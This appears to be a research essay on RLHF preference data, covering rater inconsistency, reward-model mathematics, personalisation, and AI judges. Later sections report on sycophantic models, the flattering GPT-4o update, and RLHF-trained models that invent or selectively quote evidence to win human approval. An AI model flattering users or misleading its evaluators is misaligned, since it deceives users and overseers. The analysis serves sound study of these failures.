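Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements came from underspecified tasks or response style rather than from annotators' mistakes. If so, more careful raters would not remove them. An annotator who thinks of the country and one who thinks of the state are like the students who compared faces with different mothers, and a clearer prompt would settle their disagreement. Disagreement over style is closer to a matter of private taste. However, the classes describe how two answers differ, so a difference in length does not prove that length decided anyone's choice.

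PRISM, a dataset by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), links the profiles of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their ratings in 8,011 conversations with 21 AI models. Participants wrote their own prompts, and Kirk and colleagues encouraged many of them to discuss values or controversial subjects. In the opening turn, each participant scored up to four answers from 1 to 100. Different groups tended to raise different subjects, and the ranking of the models depended on who was in the sample. Companies that each recruit raters from a different country could therefore choose different models as the best.

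PRISM is less informative about whether people in different countries would disagree over the same answer. Participants chose their own subjects, so Chileans and Americans may have scored a model differently because they asked it different things. Only the British and American samples were built to represent their populations. PRISM also can't be used to calculate an agreement rate like those in the table, since few participants saw the same answers.

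### Do the labels record preferences at all?

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should ask whether raters have preferences before asking how to combine them. In a classic 1964 study of public opinion, the political scientist Philip Converse asked the same people the same questions at different times. On several issues, people's earlier and later answers were only weakly related, which suggested that many of them had no opinion and had answered to be cooperative. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that the same happens when people rate AI answers, especially on unfamiliar questions about values. They divide raters' responses into four types.

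| Type | What the response reflects | Typical sign | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | Very different scores for the same content, with no plausible reason | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Scores change with the wording | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
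| Measurement artefact | Confusion or careless reading | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real value or taste, perhaps still unsettled | Similar scores across time and wording | Use it for training |

They propose four tests of consistency to tell these apart. A rater should judge the same item similarly at different times (temporal consistency), when the request is reworded (framing), and when the two answers are shown in the opposite order (order). A rater should also take similar positions on different items that concern the same value (cross-item consistency). For choices between two answers, the temporal score is the share of repeated items on which the rater makes the same choice, so someone choosing at random scores about 0.5.

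Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these tests miss raters who consistently interpret the question differently. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Detecting this requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups respond to each item.

They applied the temporal test to PRISM, looking for people who had scored the same answer from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases and classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another was scoring a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive, and gave it 87 and then 54.

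The framing test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

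### Does inconsistency mean there is no preference?

A person can have a preference and still be inconsistent. Suppose someone would choose answer A 75 per cent of the time. If asked twice, they would make the same choice with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, not far above the 0.5 expected from random choice. But if 100 people like this each chose once, about 75 would choose A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such labels can be worth using, but they worry that a model of random variation would treat them the same as labels from people with no view.

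A rater's scores can also change while their preferences stay the same. Someone who is generous in the morning and strict in the afternoon might score two answers 90 and 80, then 60 and 50, but prefer the first both times. Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence comes from scores, whereas many preference labels come from comparing answers directly.

The PRISM cases are limited evidence of unstable scoring. The search began with 136 pairs of conflicting scores for nearly identical prompts, but only 65 pairs involved identical answers, and scoring different answers differently isn't inconsistent. The 44 remaining cases also can't show how common instability is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

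Some of the repeated ratings may also have been given at the same time. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, participants scored two answers from the same model, and these could be identical. One reply that received both 100 and 50 begins "You're welcome!" and mentions tips on "investing your money". A reply this specific is unlikely to have come up in two separate conversations. The participant may have been looking at two copies at once and had to pick one to continue, in which case the scores are little evidence of whether the person's opinion changed. The scores for the greeting "Hi there!" could have been affected by the other answers on the screen, since it may look poor beside a warmer reply and excellent beside a broken one.

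The label "non-attitude" also depends on the researchers' judgement that nobody could have a real preference about the content. They applied it to all 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings, and to none of the 18 cases involving subjective opinions, values or creative tasks. They treat this pattern as support for their categories, but it is largely a result of their coding rules, which were partly based on the type of content. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that an absent attitude and a very unstable one can produce the same scores.

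The framing results are stronger because 90 or more people rated each pair, though there were only three pairs. The two reactor prompts had average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7. Random answering would not shift ratings consistently in one direction, so the wording affected people in a similar way, perhaps because "ignoring alarms" sounds more reckless. Two prompts about finding security flaws in an app had almost equal averages, 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22 per cent of people rated them more than 30 points apart. These differences went both ways and largely cancelled out, which looks more like individual noise.

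### Whom does filtering remove?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. To measure changes like this, they simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking a majority vote, with 50 as the boundary between harmless and harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11.

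PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes amount to about 11 per cent. Adding the 11 changes that came from removing the *consistent* annotators gives 28, or 18.7 per cent, so the published figure may include both sets. Either way, the filter removed half the panel rather than a few unreliable people. The paper also reports that filtering moves average ratings by 13.2 points, but that is the gap between the two halves' averages. Dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

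A more serious problem is that this filter does not use any of the four consistency tests. It sorts prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculates

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme ÷ variance expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random.

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a value well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a value near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. For example, one prompt about weapons might ask about the history of dynamite, and another might ask for a bomb recipe. One prompt about privacy might ask where a famous executive went to college, and another might ask for a stranger's home address.

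| Rater | Dynamite history | Bomb recipe | Executive's college | Stranger's address | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, who judges by theme | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Bob, who judges each request | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 1.5 |

Bob's variance within each theme is 1,600. Random pairs of his ratings have an average variance of about 1,067, so his ratio is 1.5. The filter would keep Ann and remove Bob, even if Bob gave exactly the same ratings a month later. With more prompts in each theme, his ratio would fall towards 1, but a ratio near 1 still counts as a sign of weak preferences.

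This may help explain why the less consistent annotators were also more permissive. The correlation between a person's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Someone who regards anything on a dangerous theme as harmful will give uniformly high ratings, while someone who sees that many such questions are innocent will give lower and more varied ones. Strict raters also have less room to vary because their ratings are near the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators bias the verdicts towards permissiveness, but their data fit equally well with the filter selecting strict annotators.

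Demographic, political and psychological variables explained little or none of the inconsistency. The filter would therefore not noticeably exclude women, conservatives or older people, but it would still exclude a point of view about harm. Checking the demographics of the remaining panel would not reveal this.

A real retest would avoid much of this difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the two ratings. In their example, 500 repeated ratings add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also recommend an "unsure" option for people without a preference. They leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would produce a better reward model.

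### Raters who ask an AI

All these calculations assume that the person paid to give a label is the one who chose it. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that companies have dismissed several contractors working on OpenAI's models for using AI to do their work. Cox saw internal documents and interviewed three contractors, one of whom admitted using AI and provided what appeared to be a termination letter. Another said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said that its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes contractors once it confirms they have used AI.

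It is unclear how common this is among people who rate AI answers. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the crowd workers they had paid to summarise texts used a language model to do it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific, a company that recruits people for online surveys, found that chatbots are not yet infiltrating such data, in a study of participants whose earlier work it had judged reliable. Sean Westwood, a political scientist whose research had shown that chatbots could complete surveys undetected, pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool. Survey participants also have different incentives from people who rate answers all day.

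Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and work finished unusually fast. The first two signs appear only in written work, so reviewers can't use them to catch a contractor who just clicks on the answer a chatbot picked.

The effect on independence can be large even when the effect on agreement is small. Suppose that honest raters agree with one another 73 per cent of the time, and that 30 per cent of all raters secretly copy the choice of the same AI model. Suppose also that the model always makes the same choice on a given pair and agrees with honest raters 73 per cent of the time. Two raters will both be copying in 9 per cent of cases, so overall agreement is

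0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × 0.73 = 75.4 per cent.

A developer would see a slight improvement. But in about 16 per cent of panels of five, at least three raters would be copying the model, so it alone would determine the majority label. If the model favours long answers, for example, those panels will too, and their agreement will look like independent support.

Careless raters lower agreement. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. If 30 per cent of raters chose at random, agreement would fall from 73 to about 61 per cent, and a developer would probably notice. Agreement checks would tend to catch these raters but miss those who copy an AI. A retest would also miss raters who copy, as long as the AI kept giving the same answer.

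## What does a model learn from raters who disagree, or who share a bias?

A reward model can learn from a disputed comparison how the raters split, but not why. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. Let *r*(A) and *r*(B) be the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and let *g* be the gap *r*(A) − *r*(B). The formula predicts that a rater will choose A with probability

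*P* = exp(*r*(A)) ÷ [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))] = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−*g*)].

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a wider gap brings *P* closer to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share *p* of raters chose A, that means minimising

−*p* ln *P* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *P*).

The slope of this expression with respect to *g* is *P* − *p*, so the minimum is where the prediction equals the raters' actual split. Solving *P* = *p* for the gap gives

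*g* = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

When 60 per cent of raters choose A, the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether every rater is nearly indifferent and would pick A six times out of ten, or 60 per cent would always pick A and find B useless while the other 40 per cent would always pick B and find A offensive. If raters are nearly indifferent, it hardly matters which answer a chatbot gives, but if they are split, either answer will serve many users badly.

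### From a small gap to a one-sided model

The developer next trains the language model to write answers that score highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Pursuing the score alone can produce strange text, so the developer also sets a penalty, *β*, for departing from the original model. The ideal compromise between score and penalty is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(score ÷ *β*),

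where ∝ means "is proportional to". Training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(*g* ÷ *β*). For a 60/40 split, that is 1.5^(1/*β*). The table shows how often the trained model would give A if the original model gave A and B equally often.

| Raters who chose A | Score gap | *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
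| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

With a penalty of 1, the model reproduces the raters' 60/40 split. Lowering the penalty to 0.1 raises the odds to 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1, so the answer that 40 per cent of raters chose almost disappears. The odds also depend on the original model. If it gave A only a fifth of the time, the same penalty would produce final odds of about 14 to 1. Real training only approximates this calculation, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

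### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model. This usually includes the rater's identity and how they understood the instructions.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its users, most of whom come from high-income families. These users would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 per cent of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 50 points. Mentioning it brings an average gain of

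0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 points.

But the alternative wins 80 per cent of the comparisons, so the grant information scores ln 4, or 1.39, lower. More labels would not help, because every rater would make the same choice even if the low-income students gained only 0.1 points each, in which case mentioning the grant would do more harm than good on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of the average benefits from comparisons alone. The learned order is correct in some cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer.

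When raters compare more than two answers, each answer's score depends on all the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores follow the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of the vote against the others. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of the vote against each rival. B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, an average of 70, so B gets the highest score although most raters prefer A. B may well be a sensible compromise, but it would lose to A without C in the comparison. Raters can also gain by lying about their preferences. If the majority falsely ranked B last, B's average would fall to 40 and A would come first.

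### Giving each answer a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, which gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the predicted probability of choosing A is

Φ((*μ*A − *μ*B) ÷ √(*σ*A² + *σ*B²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A 60/40 split requires the fraction in brackets to be about 0.25. The means could be 0.25 apart with a combined spread of 1, or 2.5 apart with a combined spread of 10. A single comparison still can't separate mild preferences from strong ones, so the model has to infer the spread from other comparisons. For example, an answer that often beats excellent answers and often loses to poor ones must have a wide range.

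To test the method, the researchers used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. In half of the pairs they used, raters had picked the more helpful answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. When the researchers trained a bell-curve model on both halves without marking which was which, differences between answers accounted for 53 per cent of the variance in scores. The figure was 89 per cent for the helpfulness labels alone and 77 per cent for the harmlessness labels alone, so the method detected that the mixed data lacked information about how raters had chosen.

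They then compared the scores of safe and harmful answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The distributional model in this table used a list of possible scores instead of a bell curve.

| Reward model and labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Matched raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
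| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is a value near the bottom of each answer's range, so it is low if the answer does badly by either standard. The improvement came entirely from using this score, since the distributional model's average scores were worse than the ordinary model's. Using it lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 percentage points. These figures come from reward models scoring existing answers, and a chatbot trained on those scores might behave differently.

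### Acceptable answers that lose the vote

A forced choice also fails to record that a rater would have accepted both answers. If asked when Malaysia became independent, a chatbot could reasonably say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that picking one winner discards valid answers. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged AI answers to 107 prompts about local matters such as language, religion and work. Each prompt went to three people, who marked each of its three answers as acceptable or not.

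For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three people. This is weak evidence of a hidden consensus, because participants accepted 65 per cent of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, at least two of the three would have accepted a given answer 72 per cent of the time, and about 80 per cent of prompts would have had at least two such answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For a prompt about a village proverb, all three people accepted an answer that gave practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult.

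Chua and colleagues also report that answer A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although a majority had accepted each about equally often (on 79, 80 and 73 prompts). Answers tied for first place on 44 prompts, so much of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties.

They did not train a reward model. An ordinary one would give similar scores to two answers with similar support, not just keep the more popular one. The less popular answer would mostly disappear later, when training with a weak penalty turned a 60/40 preference between two acceptable answers into odds of 58 to 1.

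### Comparing the remedies

Suppose that users fall into two groups, and that three answers have these values for them:

| Answer | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An ordinary reward model would rank A first, because A wins 60 per cent of the vote against each of the others. If a distributional model had somehow learned the true values, its cautious score would favour C. A group-aware objective such as MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the group that does worst, would also favour C. A personalised system would give A to the majority and B to the minority, so everyone would get an answer worth 1.

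Each remedy has a drawback. Cautious scoring marks down any answer that some raters dislike, whether they have a serious objection or labelled carelessly, so it may favour bland answers. Group-aware training requires knowing or guessing the groups, and can sacrifice a lot to help the worst-off one. The rule would still select C over A even if C were worth only 0.1 to everybody. Chua and colleagues add that a method can account for different groups and still give everyone the same answer.

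Personalisation needs information about each user, and may lead a model to tell people what they already believe. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages designed to elicit undeserved agreement with the user's claim. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The study changed only the models' input, not their training, so a model trained on personalised rewards might do better or worse. Personalisation would help the student who needs to hear about the Pell Grant, but it could harm a student who is wrong about the application deadline if the model agrees with the mistake.

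### Flattery

None of these remedies detects a bias that all the raters share. If every rater prefers flattering answers, the scores fall in a narrow range, the groups agree, and the labels look clean. Averaging more raters does not remove the bias either, so researchers have to look for it by comparing the labels with something else.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured how far human preferences encourage it, using 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate each feature's effect with the others held constant. This model correctly predicted 71.3 per cent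 of the raters' choices in pairs it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of a rater's choice, but not always the strongest. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of choosing an answer by more than about 6 points, from 50 to 56 per cent. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to choose an answer. The method depends on GPT-4's descriptions of the answers and can't rule out the influence of unlisted features.

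But agreeing with a user is often right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated valid claims from invalid and disputed ones. They used an AI grader to rate how far each answer agreed with the user. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92 per cent of 299 test items. They applied it to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers played the user. In Chatbot Arena, people voted on answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values and used raters recruited in five countries.

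The gap in this table is the share of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Disputed, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

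Both answers often agreed with the user to the same degree. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third. In HH-RLHF, the preference was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, so much of the apparent preference for flattery there may be a preference for correct answers. The pattern was reversed in Chatbot Arena, which is more worrying. Unlike Sharma's analysis, these comparisons do not hold other features constant, so the more agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways.

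Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims fits this idea, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

### Length and confident tone

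The evidence here on length and tone is less direct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite research showing that people often approve flawed answers that are assertive or long-winded. They also describe an experiment by Singhal and colleagues, who trained a model against a reward model built from votes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The trained model wrote longer answers of lower quality. Assertiveness was one of the 23 features in Sharma's analysis, so its separate effect on raters in HH-RLHF was at most about 6 points.

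The effect of length is hard to isolate because a longer answer usually contains more information. In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed each one with answers that corrected it. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the endorsement, and even for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher only 45 per cent of the time. Much of the 95 per cent result is therefore due to the bare corrections' lack of explanation. The endorsements were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

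Human raters also generally preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The raters did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, and they could not look anything up.

### Familiar wording

Raters may also prefer text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this "typicality bias" and describe the score as

score = true quality + *α* × ln(probability of the text under the original model).

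A positive *α* means that more predictable text scores higher even when its quality is the same. *α* was estimated from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, by testing whether the more predictable answer got a higher rating for helpfulness. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the model used to measure predictability. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so raters may have had a good reason for some of this preference.

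Substituting the formula for the score into the earlier one for training shows that, among equally good answers,

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + *α*/*β*).

An exponent above 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a major cause of "mode collapse", in which a trained model keeps giving much the same response, such as one joke about coffee.

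The size of the effect is less clear than the formula suggests. With *α* at 0.57 and *β* at 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7, which would turn a 60/40 choice between two jokes into 94/6. But the researchers estimated *α* from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the total for the whole text. For a 20-token joke, *α* must therefore be divided by 20, which lowers the exponent to about 1.3 and turns 60/40 into only 63/37. The bias looks real but may be too weak to explain mode collapse by itself. Collapse is also not inevitable, since some combinations of model and dataset produce answers that are too varied, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026).

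As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers along with the probability of each. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when the model was asked for one answer at a time. The gain may come from asking for several answers rather than from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, on questions with many possible answers, the method did about as well as simply asking for many answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93 per cent of the possibilities, compared with 87 per cent for the request with probabilities.

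### Answers that persuade while wrong

If raters are all too easily persuaded by convincing arguments, training on their ratings could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen and colleagues tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems, both of which have known answers. They trained models to score well on imitations of human judgement, then gave people 3 minutes (10 for programs) to decide whether an answer was correct.

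| Task and reward | Increase in human approval | Increase in wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 points | 24.1 points |
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 23.5 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. People reported that the trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence from the stories.

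Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious faults in the experiment, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training code had cut the stories so short that about 87 per cent of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward models had not seen the stories at all. A model trained this way can't learn to be right, so it can improve its score only by sounding right. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer language model and the Chatbot Arena reward model, giving both the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent.

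They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. They also accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers. But the original figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary training, and better evidence of what can happen when a reward model has no access to the facts.

### Why optimisation enlarges a small bias

The largest effect of any one feature in Sharma's analysis was a preference of 56 to 44, which corresponds to a score gap of only 0.24. If two answers are otherwise equally good and were equally likely before training, training at *β* = 0.1 makes the model about 11 times as likely to give the preferred answer as the other.

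Training enlarges differences in quality by the same factor. If a correct answer gets 0.5 points for accuracy and a flattering one gets 0.24 for flattery, the correct answer leads by 0.26, and its odds against the flattering one become about 13 to 1. If accuracy gets only 0.1, perhaps because raters can't easily check the facts, the odds become about 4 to 1 in favour of the flattering answer. So training increases flattery when raters reward it more than the accuracy they can detect, and reduces it otherwise.

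Shapira and colleagues confirmed this pattern. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*N*. As *N* grew, the chosen response agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

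Even a tiny advantage in score can be decisive with this method. If half of a model's responses agree with the user and these always score slightly higher, the highest-scoring of eight responses will agree 99.6 per cent of the time. However, the method can only select from responses the model produces, so if the model never endorses a false belief, the selected response won't either.

Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-*N* sampling with Claude 2's reward model made answers less likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief. But some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's actual training, including praise for arguments that the user said they liked. Some sycophancy was present before that training began, so human preferences were not the only cause.

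### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes in the update weakened its main reward signal.

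Agreement among users made the problem harder to see. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of the company's testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users in a trial comparison rated it well, and the company went ahead. Users may be poor at noticing sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. Many users could therefore have given a thumbs-up sincerely and independently, and still have rewarded sycophancy.

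### Do corrections work?

OpenAI dealt with the immediate problem by restoring an earlier version. It also announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would change its training methods and the model's standing instructions. Experiments give a better idea of whether a reward itself can be corrected.

One simple correction is to ask for the truth. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation that their reward model scored with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. This version consistently selected less sycophantic answers than the ordinary one, but there was a lot of room for improvement. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model's highest-scoring of 4,096 answers was sycophantic about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for an ideal judge that always chose a truthful answer if there was one.

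Another correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. If such answers score 0.24 too high, subtracting 0.24 removes the advantage before training can enlarge it. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of the right size stops sycophancy from rising above its original level while changing the trained model as little as possible. They did not test the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N*.

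Applying the penalty requires detecting when a model agrees with a user and knowing which of the user's beliefs are false. If the detector makes mistakes, training will tend to reinforce answers that escape the penalty, such as those that endorse a false belief too subtly for the detector to notice. Penalizing all agreement would be easier, but it would also penalize a model for correctly telling users that they are right.

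## Does agreement show that an AI judge judges well?

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares texts in place of a person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used one to detect agreement with the user, and developers use them to compare chatbots and filter out harmful answers. To check a judge, developers usually have people rate a sample of the same items, then calculate the correlation between the judge's scores and the people's average ratings or, for labels, how often the judge matches the majority. A high figure shows that the judge can predict these people's judgments, which means it judges well only if the people do.

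### How high can the correlation go?

Even a judge that predicted people perfectly would not reach a correlation of 1, because a panel's average contains noise. Let *T* be the average rating that an item would get from an unlimited number of similar raters. The actual panel's average is *Y* = *T* + *E*, where *E* is noise unrelated to *T*. A perfect judge would give every item the score *T*. The covariance of *T* and *Y* is then simply the variance of *T*, so

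correlation of *T* and *Y* = Var(*T*) ÷ √(Var(*T*) × Var(*Y*)) = √(Var(*T*) ÷ Var(*Y*)) = √*R*.

*R* is the reliability of the panel's average, the share of its variance that isn't noise. If any two raters correlate at 0.4, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three raters a reliability of 0.67, so the highest correlation a judge can have with that average is √0.67, or 0.82. A second panel of three similar people would correlate with the first at only 0.67, because its averages contain noise too. An AI judge whose scores contain less noise can therefore match a panel better than another human panel does, even if it has no information that the people lack.

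*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling from a single set of ratings. The variance of an item's ratings, divided by the number of raters, gives the noise in its average. Subtracting the typical noise from Var(*Y*) leaves Var(*T*). Cumlin applied this to a model that predicts how good people think speech recordings sound. Across 2,500 recordings, the model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.87 and the ceiling was 0.95. For recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was 0.39 and the ceiling was 0.70. Dividing 0.39 by 0.70 gives 0.56, an estimate of the model's correlation with ratings without noise, so noisy ratings explain only part of the low correlation for these recordings.

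*Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives the same limit and concludes that a model close to it probably has little room for improvement, but this applies only to predicting those raters' ratings. *T* includes every bias that the raters share, so if they all prefer long answers, the "perfect" judge also scores long answers higher. When Cumlin uses the formula to predict how well two panels' ratings will match, he has to assume that the panels have similar biases.

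### One judge, two panels

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI judge, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, with two panels that had rated the same texts. The texts come from SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries by 16 systems, each of which summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

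| Quality | Judge with experts | Judge with crowd | Experts with crowd | One crowdworker with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer would think the judge fairly good from the expert ratings alone, but useless from the crowd ratings alone. Noise in the ratings does not explain the difference. The reliability of the average ratings was between 0.71 and 0.96 for the experts and about 0.83 for the crowd, so a perfect predictor of the crowd could have reached a correlation of 0.91. For coherence, the correlation between the two panels was 0.04, and correcting for noise in both raises it only to 0.05.

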